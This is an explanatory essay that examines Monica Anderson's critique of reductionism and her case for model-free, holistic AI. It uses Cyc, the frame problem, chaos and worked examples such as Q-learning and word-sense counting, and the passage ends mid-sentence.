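# Monica Anderson's critique of reductionism and case for model-free holistic methods

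## Background: rule-based AI, reductionism and Monica Anderson's work

Monica Anderson is a Swedish-born AI researcher in Silicon Valley who works outside universities and the large laboratories. She argues that science and the kind of AI that adopted its methods solve problems by first reducing the world to a simple model. In her view, this fails in "bizarre" domains such as language and life, which are too entangled and ambiguous to reduce. She says a machine that handles such domains has to learn from experience, and its designers should supply no theory of the domain.

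Anderson uses "model" to mean any simplified description that people make before they start on a problem, such as an equation, a set of rules or a computer program. She calls methods that don't use a model "model-free", and the outlook behind them "holism", which treats a phenomenon as a unit in its surroundings. In a comment under *Monica Anderson* (2012), an article on the technology blog Plus Ultra Tech, she credited the word "bizarre" to Kirstie Bellman, who spoke of "bizarre systems" at an engineering conference in 1997, and to Steven Kercel, in whose work Anderson first saw it.

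### Cyc, or common sense by hand

Anderson argues mainly against "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in which programs reason by applying hand-written rules to symbols. The most persistent attempt at it is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat launched in 1984. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, Lenat recalled that he and his colleagues at Stanford had been building robots, language programs and expert systems (programs that stand in for a human specialist), and kept hitting "the very same brick wall". The programs did well at first but then failed because they had no general knowledge of the world, so Lenat set out to write that knowledge down.

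The method has two parts. People put each fact or rule into a formal logical language, which removes the ambiguity of English. A second program, the inference engine, then works mechanically through the stored statements and derives whatever follows from them. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give a tiny example of such a deduction, which in logical dress looks like this:

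- For every x, if x is a country, then x has borders.
- Andorra is a country.
- Therefore Andorra has borders.

Chaining enough of these steps together produces less trivial results. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a case in which Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. An organizational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. Cyc also had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other, so it could infer that these two were acquainted without being told.

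In 1984, Lenat asked about half a dozen colleagues, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, how many rules common sense requires. To his surprise, they all estimated around a million. One reasoned that a person can fix perhaps one item in long-term memory every 30 seconds, and considered how many a ten-year-old could have stored. (Taken literally, with 16 waking hours a day, that gives about seven million, so the estimates agreed less closely than they seemed to.) Another multiplied the vocabulary of a fluent speaker by the number of things one would have to say about each word. A third counted the statements in a short encyclopedia article on grebes, a kind of waterfowl, and multiplied by the number of articles. Writing a million rules seemed likely to take one person one or two centuries, so a large enough team could manage it.

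Cyc needed tens of millions of statements, ten times the original estimate, such as "if you turn a full coffee cup upside down, the contents fall out". This was despite the staff making each statement as general as they could. For example, they wrote one rule covering any two biological groups instead of stating separately that no mouse is a moose. To find out what was missing, they read ordinary texts and asked what the writer had left unsaid. If Fred Smith robbed a bank and the next sentence has him starting a 20-year term, a reader infers the arrest, the trial and the verdict, and Cyc needed rules for all of these steps.

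Lenat said his team took about five years to accept that the knowledge base as a whole could not be consistent. They split it into separate contexts and settled for consistency within each. Lenat compared this to the way people know that the earth is round but live from day to day as though it were flat, and don't picture someone they are talking to in Australia as upside down. This admission bears directly on Anderson's argument, because even the people most committed to modelling the everyday world gave up on a single model of it. Lenat concluded that modelling needed many local models, not that it was a mistake, and he carried on.

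On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat said Cyc's common-sense layer was nearly finished and that most new work went into applications, such as hospital care and clogged oil pipes. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, calls the project a failure because, after about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, there was still no sign of the moment Lenat had predicted, when Cyc would have enough knowledge to keep learning by reading on its own. Both accounts can be true, since Cyc became a product that companies could use but not a general intelligence. Its history is good evidence that writing common sense by hand takes far more money and labor than its designers expected. It is weaker evidence for Anderson's larger claim that the approach cannot work in principle, since one project can fail for many reasons.

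A program that learns from examples does not need anyone to type in the rule about coffee cups. During training, a language model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the same mistake less likely. After enough adjustments, it will continue a sentence about an overturned cup with a word like "spilled", although no line of its code mentions cups. Its knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between simple units, not in human-readable sentences like Cyc's.

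That readability is the best thing about Cyc, and Lenat and Marcus emphasize it. An inference engine can display every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact, whereas statistical training is designed to produce plausible output, which may or may not be correct. They also concede that a logic expressive enough for anything one can say in English makes the engine "much too slow" unless its builders find ways around the problem, as they say Cyc's builders did. They proposed combining the two kinds of system.

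Anderson emphasizes learning. She demands that the machine, rather than the programmer, make any models of the subject it uses. She does not claim that a trained machine contains no models.

### What "reductionism" means here

Anderson calls the habit she attacks reductionism, which is unfortunate because philosophers already use the word for several other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes these meanings with some care.

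One form of reductionism, which philosophers call ontological reduction, is the claim that everything consists of simpler parts. In biology, this means that an organism is nothing more than molecules and their interactions. Most philosophers and biologists now accept some version of this claim, though they still argue about the details.

Reductionism can also be advice about how to investigate and explain things. *Some limitations of reductionism about epistemology* (2022) defines it as the strategy of breaking things into smaller pieces and working out how the pieces fit together. A biologist following this strategy would explain an animal's behaviour by studying its cells, and then the chemistry of those cells. This advice is more controversial than the claim about what exists. Critics say that researchers who only look at smaller parts will systematically miss features that appear at higher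 levels.

Philosophers also use the word for a relation between theories, where the older or higher-level theory follows logically from a more basic one. The standard test case was whether classical genetics, the study of inherited traits that goes back to Mendel, follows from molecular biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers have come to doubt that substantive reductions of this kind are possible.

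None of these straightforwardly implies another. Someone can believe that a cat is made entirely of molecules and still think molecules are the wrong place to start when explaining why it fears the vacuum cleaner.

Anderson uses "reductionism" in yet another sense, to mean solving problems with simplified models. In *Experimental Epistemology*, she writes that nobody can begin to use science until they have decided which model to use. To arrive at a model, a person starts with a messy real situation and discards what is irrelevant until something usable is left, such as an equation. Anderson calls this discarding "epistemic reduction", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia uses differently, for reducing one body of knowledge to another.

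A falling stone shows what she has in mind. Suppose someone drops a stone from a bridge 20 metres above the water and wants to know when it will land. The school formula is

t = √(2h/g)

where h is the height and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The answer is roughly two seconds. But before anyone could use the formula, someone had to decide that the stone's colour didn't matter, nor its owner, nor the air. The formula has no way of making that decision. Drop a sheet of paper from the same bridge and the answer comes out badly wrong, because the air, which was safe to ignore for the stone, now does most of the work. Knowing which case one is in comes from experience, and in Anderson's view that is the step AI research should try to get machines to perform for themselves.

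The formula also treats the stone as a single lump, with no reference to minerals or molecules, so it is reductionist in Anderson's sense without explaining anything through smaller parts. Cyc's coffee-cup rule similarly leaves out almost everything about cups, including what they are made of.

Anderson can therefore reject reductionism without denying that brains and ecosystems consist of ordinary matter. Her own descriptions assume that they do. In *Monica Anderson* (2011), an earlier article in the Plus Ultra Tech series, she traces one kind of complexity to "the high degree of interconnectedness between the components", and gives the human brain as one example. This explanation doesn't require a life force or an immaterial mind. Pointing out that people are made of atoms doesn't rebut her, because her claim is about what a person can leave out and still get the right answer.

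The two targets overlap in places, because isolating a part is a very common way to get a simple model. In the same article, Anderson defines holistic analysis as viewing a phenomenon as a unit and taking its environment into account, and she complains that a squirrel in a laboratory behaves differently from one in the wild. She is partly objecting to studying things by taking them out of their surroundings or breaking them up.

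John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology, thinks the contrast between reductionism and holism is a myth. In *More on reductionism*, Wilkins (2013) points out that nobody can identify every variable in a complex system, so scientists model a few aspects and see how much that explains. He says any competent reductionist also looks at how the parts interact. Wilkins was writing about historians and critics of genetics and doesn't mention Anderson. His description of what scientists do is very close to hers, but he regards the practice as sensible.

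A reader replied beneath the post that few holists had ever objected to using simplified models as a tool. They objected to the belief that such models are more real than the thing modelled. If that's right, Anderson is an unusual holist, since she objects to the tool itself, at least for some subjects. Wilkins's point about interactions also means that she can't just say reductionists ignore them. She needs the stronger claim that language or life involves too many interactions, of too many kinds, for people to capture in any model they could write.

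### Career and sources

Anderson spent years building the kind of system she now criticizes. *Monica Anderson Biography* lists a master's degree in computer science from Linköping University in Sweden, then a career in "industrial strength 20th Century AI". She worked mainly on natural language processing (programs that handle human language) and with Lisp, the programming language long associated with GOFAI. She also worked at Google until 2006.

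Anderson says that on 1 January 2001 she began her own research on how a computer could learn language without being given a grammar. In her biography, she describes this work as "entirely self funded" from Google income and stock options, short jobs and consulting. Later on the same page, she writes that she recently lost her main patron of more than five years, so the description can't be quite complete. The company behind the research is Syntience, and a talk notice from the Northwest AGI Forum lists her as its Director of Research.

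Anderson has presented her argument almost entirely in places she runs. Her website artificial-intuition.com dates from 2007 and is named after her term for machine intelligence built out of many small learned recognitions instead of logical steps. For five years she ran a twice-monthly AI meetup in the San Francisco Bay Area, which met more than 100 times and often included an hour in which she led the audience through her ideas. Ghost, the publishing platform that carries her second site, *Experimental Epistemology*, lists three essays there from June 2017, starting with "Why AI Works". Her most recent outlet is the Substack newsletter *Zeroth Principles of AI*, whose motto is "Machine Learning is not Scientific." Its posts include "AI Laughs At NP-Hardness" from August 2024 and "Beyond Science", subtitled "Holism Will Dominate The 21st Century", from May 2025.

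Anderson writes in her biography that she has no academic publications because she has been outside academia since college, and even the preprint server arXiv would require two published authors to vouch for her.

Peer review matters more for some of her claims than for others. Any reader can assess an argument about whether models can capture language, and peer review would add little beyond a few sharper objections. Her claims about software are harder to check. Anderson reports that her own language-learning program matches far more expensive systems on certain narrow tasks, but she protects the work as a trade secret. She has published a description of the algorithm, some test data and access to a running server, so outsiders can check the program's answers but cannot repeat the training. She also designed the test herself. Some of her biographical claims need care too. She says that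 fewer than ten people can match her 23 years of research on large language models, but those 23 years include work on her own program, which works quite differently from the systems most people mean by the term.

Little published criticism addresses Anderson by name. The Plus Ultra Tech articles mostly quote her and explain her terms, and interviews such as Provoke.fm's *Holistic Principles and AI* let her set out her views. The most useful objections therefore come from people like Wilkins and Lenat, who were not writing about her.

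Her views have also shifted over the years, so dates matter. In a comment on the 2011 article *Monica Anderson*, someone signing as "syntience" and clearly speaking for Anderson still insisted that animals and people understand the world through patterns, not models. The commenter added that this stance on the difference had "softened" a bit.

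## The first argument: why language and life resist models (2007 to 2011)

Anderson's early case against rule-based AI is mostly an argument about logic. The Plus Ultra Tech articles of December 2011 and January 2012 give much of it in her own words. As numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Logic can only work on a model, meaning a set of statements that already describes the subject.
2. A model that people write in advance is reliable only if its subject is stable and they can separate it from its surroundings.
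3. Bizarre domains, such as language and life, are neither stable nor separable.
4. So nobody can write a reliable model of a bizarre domain for logic to work on.
5. Intelligence consists largely of coping with bizarre domains.
6. So logic cannot be the basis of intelligence.

Anderson adds an observation about people: most of them are intelligent even though nobody ever taught them logic.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Step 1 is hard to dispute. For example, Cyc's inference engine could conclude nothing about Andorra until somebody gave it statements about countries. Steps 2 and 3 are easier to dispute. To support step 3, Anderson drew a diagram of 16 problems that, in her view, affect, often several at a time, the life sciences, the study of meaning and any attempt to model the world. The main ones concern chaos, inseparability, ambiguity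 and emergence.

### Chaos

Anderson holds that nobody can reliably predict a chaotic system, and that predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. According to the 2011 article *Monica Anderson*, she thinks such systems have at least one of three properties.

- **Complexity.** Usually this means dense interaction between parts that may be quite simple, as with the cells of a brain, a group of people or the words in a sentence. Sometimes the complexity is inside the parts, as in a large piece of software.
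- **Non-linear parts.** A nerve cell does nothing until its input passes a threshold and then fires completely, so a slightly stronger input can make no difference or all the difference.
- **Parts with memory.** A nerve cell's response also depends on its internal chemistry and structure, which keep changing.

None of these is enough to make a system chaotic. A light switch has memory because it stays in its last position, and a thermostat is non-linear because it is either on or off. A thousand weights joined by idealized springs interact densely, yet a physicist can break their motion into simple, independent vibrations and calculate where every weight will be next year.

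Chaos doesn't require many parts either. Mathematicians often illustrate it with the doubling map, which consists of one number between 0 and 1 and one rule: double the number and keep only the fractional part. So 0.8 becomes 1.6, which becomes 0.6. Here is what happens to two starting values that differ by one part in a thousand:

| Steps | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.1001 |
|---|---|---|
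| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1001 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6016 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.6256 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.0096 |

Each step doubles the gap. After 12 steps, the original difference of 0.0001 has grown by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, to about 0.41, enough to carry the second number past 1 and back to almost 0. Forecasting one step further requires one more binary digit of the starting value. Real measurements have a limited number of digits, so the forecast eventually becomes worthless.

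But the doubling map has a complete model that is only one line long. Unpredictability therefore doesn't show that a system is impossible to model, which is what Anderson's argument requires. The model is useful even where forecasting fails, because it gives the rate at which errors grow and so how long a forecast can be trusted. It also implies that, from a typical starting number, half of the values will fall below 0.5 in the long run. Similarly, weather forecasters know the physics of the atmosphere well and can forecast tomorrow's rain, but not the rain on a particular day three months away.

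Part of the confusion comes from the word "chaos". *Chaotic Logic* (1994) criticizes popular writing for using it as a synonym for the science of complex systems. Chaos theory is about deterministic rules that produce apparently random behaviour, while complex systems science is about what large numbers of interacting parts do together. Anderson's remarks on prediction belong to chaos theory, and those on dense interaction to complex systems science.

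Researchers who study complex systems also build models of them. *Chaotic Logic* cites the work of Alan Perelson, Rob de Boer and others, who made computer models of the immune system. Immune cells interact densely, respond to thresholds and retain a memory of past infections, so the immune system has all three of Anderson's properties. Their work still counts as modeling even if it explains a general pattern without predicting how a particular patient will be doing next week.

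Chaos also seems largely irrelevant to language, because understanding a sentence doesn't require long-range predictions of what the speaker will say.

### Inseparability

Anderson gives three reasons why bizarre domains resist being taken apart, which she calls internal, external and temporal. The internal one is the sheer number of combinations. Suppose every object in some domain has 20 properties, and each property has 10 possible values. The number of different cases is then

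10 × 10 × ... × 10 (20 times) = 10²⁰

or a hundred billion billion. A computer that checked a million cases per second would need about three million years to get through them, and one more property would make it thirty million. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this difficulty the "curse of dimensionality" in 1957. In a comment under the 2012 article *Monica Anderson*, Anderson pointed out that Kirstie Bellman, who coined "bizarre systems", is his daughter.

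The number is correct, but people don't normally write models by listing cases. The formula for the falling stone covers every possible height in one line. If the 20 properties each contribute separately to the result, a model needs only 20 × 10 = 200 numbers. If every pair of properties also interacts, the 190 pairs have 100 combinations each, which adds 19,000 numbers. The full 10²⁰ matters only if every combination behaves in a way unrelated to the others.

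If the world were like that, learning from examples would fail too. A billion examples would cover one case in a hundred billion and give the learner no information about the rest. Anderson mentions machine learning as a field that suffers from the explosion, so the explosion can't by itself be a reason to prefer learning to modelling. Both methods depend on the subject having some regularity, and they differ in whether people or the machine must find it. A computer can adjust 19,000 numbers in a moment, whereas a team of people would need years, and language surely involves many more than 20 properties. This is a good practical argument for letting the machine find the regularity, but it doesn't show that a model is impossible.

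Anderson's external reason is that a system "cannot be separated from its environment". Besides the squirrel in the laboratory, she mentions ecologies, whose plants and animals are too intertwined to isolate, and blood, which behaves differently in a test tube than in a body. These examples show that scientists can draw a model's boundary in the wrong place. A physiologist studying circulating blood can include the vessels and the flow.

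Language is a better example than blood because it's unclear where its boundary would go. "It's cold in here" can be a remark about the temperature or a request to close the window, depending on who is speaking, whose house it is and perhaps whether the two people argued at breakfast. Almost any fact could matter. Cyc's staff met the same difficulty when they tried to write down everything that a short news story leaves unsaid.

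The temporal reason is that these systems never stop changing, so any static analysis "will instantly become obsolete". This is wrong as a general claim about models, because many of them describe change. The formula for the stone, for example, relates height to time. Anderson's argument is stronger where the rules themselves change, as when "tablet" came to mean a kind of computer and every hand-made dictionary needed a new entry. But a program that learned from examples would also have missed the new meaning if it had stopped learning before the word changed.

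### The frame problem

The 2011 article connects Anderson's combinatorial explosion to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They were working on a logical language for actions, later called the situation calculus, in which each action leads from one situation to the next. A program that reasons purely by logic can use only its statements and what follows from them. If one statement is that painting a door red makes the door red, the program can't conclude that the door is still closed afterwards, or that the lamp is still on. Each action needs a separate statement for every property it leaves unchanged. With 50 possible actions and 40 properties, that could mean up to 2,000 statements, nearly all of them about things that stay the same.

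*Monica Anderson* quotes a 2004 paper as saying that it took 30 years to reach a conclusion about this problem, then says that it "remains essentially unsolved". Anderson's commenter "syntience" agreed. This was out of date for the problem that McCarthy and Hayes described. In 1991, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter showed how to replace the long list with one rule for each property, naming everything that can change it. For example, the door is red after an action if the action painted it red, or if it was already red and the action didn't paint it another colour. Forty such rules replace the 2,000 statements, and the program can infer that everything else stays as it was.

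Reiter's solution works only if the author of the rules knows in advance everything that could change each property. That is reasonable for a warehouse robot but impossible in ordinary life, where a door can also change colour because of a fire, a prank or forty years of sunlight. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this wider problem famous with a story about three robots, which Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) retells. The first robot has to rescue a trolley from a room with a bomb in it. It wheels the trolley out but fails to notice that the bomb comes out with it. The second tries to work out everything that would follow from pulling the trolley, and is still doing so when the bomb goes off. The designers build the third to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still identifying them when its bomb explodes.

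Nobody has a generally accepted explanation of how a mind picks out what is relevant without first looking at everything. If Anderson means this by the frame problem, calling it unsolved is fair. Her commenter glossed it as "irreducibility of many kinds of complex systems", which is different again, since the frame problem concerns the consequences of actions and can arise in a system as simple as a room with a door and a lamp.

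The problem does support Anderson's suspicion of logic. Conscious Entities credits Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars with observing that the problem first arose in systems that could draw conclusions only through formal logic. It adds that few people would now expect such systems to succeed.

The frame problem offers less support for her suspicion of models. The Beckman Institute (2007) describes a proposal by Jonathan Waskan for computer models that work like scale models. The programmer builds a simulated object, alters it and observes the consequences, instead of writing rules about what follows from what. In a simulated version of Dennett's room, the bomb sits on the trolley, so it moves when the trolley does, without a rule about bombs on trolleys. Anderson could reply that a person still decided what to put in the simulation. It will show where the bomb ends up but not how its owner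 will feel about this. Still, Waskan's proposal uses models to get around at least part of the frame problem, and step 4 of Anderson's argument doesn't allow for that.

### Ambiguity, self-reference and emergence

Anderson groups ambiguity with incomplete and incorrect information, hypotheses, opinions and multiple points of view. She says a program that settles on one interpretation too early will be "brittle", meaning its results degrade quickly at the edge of its competence. She proposes keeping several interpretations until one has enough support. For example, "bank" in "He sat down by the bank" could mean a river's edge or a business, and the next sentence will probably make clear which.

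The number of readings to write out explicitly grows quickly, since ten words with two meanings each give a sentence 1,024 of them. Anderson therefore recommends distributed representation, in which the activity of many units together represents a concept. On this view, the brain represents "grandmother" as a pattern across a network, not in a single cell. In the passage quoted in *Monica Anderson*, she calls this a better way "to design the model". The phrase is odd from a critic of models, and it suggests that ambiguity was a reason for her to want another kind of model, one without explicit rules.

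The things on her list also differ from each other. A clean copy solves the problem of a smudged word but not of a misprint, which a second source might correct. Two people with opposite opinions may both have stated them clearly, and a program can record who holds which, much as Cyc kept separate contexts. More information won't help with "This sentence is false".

That last sentence belongs to another of Anderson's categories, self-reference, along with paradoxes and "strange loops". The 2012 article follows Douglas Hofstadter in defining a strange loop as a series of steps that each seem to go up a level but end where they began. Escher's picture of two hands drawing each other is the usual illustration. An ordinary circle of categories doesn't qualify, because if every A is a B, every B is a C and every C is an A, the three are the same class under different names. Mathematicians routinely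 use such circles to prove that things are equivalent.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which often come up in discussions of self-reference, apply to systems of axioms that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. The first theorem shows that if such a system is consistent, its language contains a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The theorems are sometimes cited as proof that any sufficiently powerful formal system contains paradoxes, but they establish incompleteness, which is much less damaging than contradiction. It's hard to see why an undecidable statement about numbers should stop anyone from modelling a kitchen or a conversation in one.

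Emergence is the vaguest of the properties. People call a property emergent when the whole has it and the parts don't. Water is liquid although no single molecule is, and a car can drive although none of its parts can. These examples differ, since water is a mass of identical molecules and a car is an arrangement of unlike parts. Engineers understand cars very well, so emergence in this sense is no obstacle to modelling. Sometimes "emergent" means that nobody understands how a property arises. That would be an obstacle, but it describes people's current knowledge, which may improve. The useful point for Anderson is that the parts interact in too many ways to follow, and she has already made it under inseparability.

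### What engineers meant by "bizarre systems"

Anderson took the term "bizarre" from Steven Kercel, who worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as did William Dress. Around 1999 the two men used it for systems that nobody can reduce to the sum of their parts. Their theory, which is stranger than Anderson's, drew heavily on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In *Why should engineers be interested in bizarre systems?*, Kercel calls a system bizarre if no computer program can fully capture it but people can still reason about it logically. This happens when something takes part in its own definition, as when an animal acts on a model of the world that includes the animal. Kercel used "absurd" for behaviour that logic can't handle at all.

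In *Epistemology and Rosen's Modeling Relation*, a paper for a conference track on bizarre systems, Dress (1999) proposed a definition of such systems based on quantum entanglement. Two entangled "coins" can each be fair, yet if one lands heads, the other is certain to land tails. Dress speculated that living cells rely on entanglement and that ordinary computers could therefore never be alive or conscious. He expected scientists to simulate the 302-cell nervous system of a nematode worm so well that the simulation would behave almost exactly like the animal, but he denied that it would be a live worm. Anderson has a different objection, that models of living things give wrong answers.

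Anderson's comment acknowledges a debt only for the word. One of Kercel's ideas resembles hers: removing a part from a bizarre system is unlikely to simply subtract that part's behaviour from the whole. But they disagree about the remedy. Kercel dismissed neural networks as mere curve fitting and thought intelligence would require a new kind of computer or computing element, whereas Anderson's commenter called understanding based on patterns "surprisingly straightforward to implement in computers". They also disagree about nature. Kercel's *When Does a Bizarre System Have the Feeling of Knowing?* cites research in neurology and psychology as evidence that living brains use models to classify things.

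### Intelligence without lessons in logic

If brains do use models, Anderson's observation that most people never study logic looks weaker, because a person's brain could follow logical rules the person has never heard of. In the same way, most small children speak in grammatical sentences before anyone teaches them grammar.

Better evidence for her view comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, who in the 1960s showed people four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which they had to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, and only about one person in ten gets it right. When later experimenters asked which drinkers in a bar to check to enforce a minimum drinking age, most people answered correctly, although the logic is the same. If people applied general logical rules,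 the subject shouldn't matter so much. They seem to rely a good deal on familiarity, as Anderson would expect.

This makes step 5 and the observation behind it fairly plausible. Step 2 is false as stated, because people have written good models of things that change constantly and have no clean boundary. Step 3 is true only to a degree, and truer of everyday language than of the immune system. Without strict versions of these two steps, Anderson can't conclude in step 4 that "nobody can write a reliable model". She can still conclude that writing a model of a subject like language by hand is so laborious that people would do better to try something else.

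## The alternative: model-free methods and the arrival of deep learning (the 2010s)

Anderson proposes replacing hand-written models with "model-free" methods, which means giving up several things that scientists and engineers are used to. In 2017, the software developer Carlos Perez listed seven of them in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine about as versatile as a person). According to Perez, Anderson says reductionist methods demand all seven. Perez only defines them, so the last column below adds an everyday example of what people lose without each.

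| Demand | What it requires | A possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The best possible answer | A delivery route is 5% longer than it needs to be |
| Completeness | All the answers | A search for a drug's side effects misses one |
| Repeatability | The same result under the same conditions | An engineer can't reproduce a fault |
| Timeliness | A result within a bounded time | The answer arrives after the decision |
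| Parsimony | The simplest theory that fully explains the data | Nobody can hold the theory in their head |
| Transparency | Knowing how the method got the result | Nobody can find the step that went wrong |
| Scrutability | Understanding the result itself | People act on an answer they don't grasp |

Some of these losses are easy to accept. A round trip through 20 towns has about 60 million billion possible routes. Exact methods avoid checking them all, but they get slow as the number of towns grows. A crude program can start from any route and reverse part of it whenever that shortens the trip, and it usually ends up within several percent of the shortest possible length.

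Timeliness seems to be on the wrong list. Lenat and Marcus conceded that speed was a problem for Cyc's logic. A typical neural network, by contrast, does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer. Repeatability is partly up to developers. Language models vary their answers largely because developers have them pick at random among likely words, and developers can switch off most of this randomness.

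Scientists, too, disagree about parsimony. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues reconsider the preference for simple explanations in light of recent successes with very complex models.

The loss of transparency is a more serious drawback. KMWorld's *Artificial intuition* warns that "pernicious biases" thrive in systems that give correct answers without reasons. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli observes that researchers who try to explain deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, have had to give up completeness to make their explanations understandable. Zerilli thinks this trade-off is broadly right.

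People may also give up transparency without gaining accuracy. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for analytics, reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her collaborators built scoring systems that fit on a single slide and predicted as well as programs whose workings nobody can follow. But a scoring system adds up points for items that people have already chosen, such as age or blood pressure, and nobody has made one that can hold a conversation.

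Anderson's own program is hard to scrutinize. As she describes it, a user who sends it a text gets back a list of identifiers for the artificial neurons that the text reached. Another program can use that list, but a human reader can't make sense of it.

### Methods that need no theory

Perez also lists 16 model-free methods, introducing them with the words "I speculate". The list is partly guesswork because Anderson had kept the details of her strategy private.

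Anderson's simplest model-free methods are trial and error, enumeration and various uses of memory. Suppose someone has forgotten the three-digit code of a padlock. Guessing at random takes 1,000 tries on average. Remembering failed guesses and not repeating them cuts this to about 500, as does enumeration (counting up from 000). Remembering the code that worked cuts the next opening to one try. The owner could also look up the code in a notebook (table lookup) or watch a neighbour dial it (mindless copying). None of these methods requires knowing how a lock works.

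Each method has an obvious limit. In a parable on Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays about reasoning, pocket calculators store every sum of numbers up to one hundred, which experts had typed in. They return an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Trial and error becomes hopeless as the possibilities multiply. A padlock with 20 digits, for example, has 10²⁰ codes.

Trial and error becomes practical again if partial success can be detected. If a worn padlock with 20 dials clicks whenever one dial is right, its owner needs at most ten tries per dial, or 200 in total.

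Evolution depends on partial success in the same way. In a genetic algorithm, a program generates many candidate solutions, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. According to QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems*, a genetic algorithm can discover a rule itself, rather than only tune the numbers in a fixed one. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that evolution and markets are wasteful and plan poorly in the short run, but they are simple and respond to real outcomes such as death and bankruptcy, so they can correct faster methods that go wrong.

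The social methods on Perez's list include narrative, consultation, delegation and markets. The padlock's owner could ask a friend for the code or pay a locksmith. Neither method requires the owner to have a model of the lock, but the locksmith may well have one.

Anderson's own texts support parts of the list. *Experimental Epistemology* attributes "all useful novelty in the universe" to variation and selection, and treats learning, recognition and abstraction as basic. The Futurists' *Bioplausible Artificial Intelligence* introduces an interview in which she proposes machine intelligence based on Darwinian selection. In April 2025, Anderson published the essay "Primitive Problem Solving Methods", subtitled "More primitive than one might think", so the interest in very simple methods is certainly hers. Perez's guesswork matters more for the social methods, which have less to do with designing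 a single program.

Anderson wants simple methods because she thinks building an intelligent system from intelligent components is "just pushing the problems down one level". If a program understands sentences because one of its parts understands words, somebody still has to explain that part. The explanation can only end at parts that understand nothing, such as a unit that adds up its inputs and passes on a number. Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI, makes a related point about what he calls "mindless learning", in which a system can get better at a task without anything in it that thinks.

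By this standard, table lookup doesn't belong on the list because it is plainly unintelligent. Abstraction and discovery don't belong either, because a theory of intelligence ought to explain them, and a designer who starts with an "abstraction component" still has to explain how that component works.

### What "model-free" excludes

In Anderson's later wording, model-free methods exclude only the models that people supply. The name suggests a machine with no models at all, and she has sometimes encouraged that reading. Flyxion, in *Epistemic Reduction and Admissible Projection*, quotes her definition "Holism is the avoidance of Models" but explains it as avoiding models made in advance, which agrees with her later wording.

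Her earlier position was stricter. According to the "syntience" comment under *Monica Anderson*, which argued for patterns over models, patterns give understanding "without the need to Reason". For example, someone who sees a leaning stack of plates knows it is about to fall, without calculating anything, because it looks like other things that fell.

It's less clear how recognition helps when the plates are glued together. Few people have seen that, yet most can work out what would happen, apparently by imagining it. They are using something that can answer questions about cases they have never seen, and most scientists would call that a model. The comment doesn't say how Anderson's stance had softened. The softening could naturally have led to letting the machine make its own models, since it then no longer matters whether one calls the contents patterns or models.

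Engineers use "model-free" differently in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A model-free program there keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation, and never predicts what the action will lead to. One standard method, Q-learning, updates the estimate after every move:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action − old estimate)

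Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to future rewards. Suppose a program in a maze estimates that turning left is worth 4. It turns left, gets no reward, and reaches a junction where it estimates that the best action is worth 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, its new estimate for turning left is 4 + 0.5 × (0 + 9 − 4) = 6.5. The program now favours turning left more strongly, although it has no map of the maze.

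A program that learned its own map and planned with it would be "model-based" to these engineers but model-free to Anderson, because nobody wrote the map. The program without a map may still rely on a programmer's description of the maze as a set of numbered junctions, which is the sort of human-made simplification she objects to. In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2025) use "model-free" in another sense, to mean that their method draws conclusions directly from the data without first fitting a probability distribution.

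### Two ways to read "bank"

An invented example shows what changes when a program learns instead of following written rules. The task is to decide whether "bank" means a river's edge or a business. A programmer might write:

1. If the sentence contains "loan", "account" or "cashier", choose the business.
2. If it contains "river", "mud" or "water", choose the river's edge.
3. Otherwise, choose the business.

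Given "She waited on the bank with a rod", the program falls through to the third rule and gets it wrong. The programmer adds "rod" to the second rule, and the program then fails on "Lightning hit the rod on the roof of the bank". Cyc's staff found that this cycle of fixes and new failures can go on for a long time.

The other program starts with 100 sentences for each meaning, and counts how many have a given word within five words of "bank". Suppose it finds this:

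| Nearby word | River's edge (100 sentences) | Business (100 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| waited | 6 | 24 |
| rod | 12 | 1 |

If the program adds the counts, it wrongly chooses the business, by 25 to 18. If it treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the proportions, the river's edge scores 0.06 × 0.12 = 0.0072 and the business scores 0.24 × 0.01 = 0.0024. The program then chooses the river's edge, by three to one, without a hand-written rule about fishing.

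*Experimental Epistemology* states the principle as "You are known by the company you keep" and says that this principle justifies embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a learning program assigns to words so that words appearing in similar contexts get similar numbers.

But people still made a lot of decisions for the counting program:

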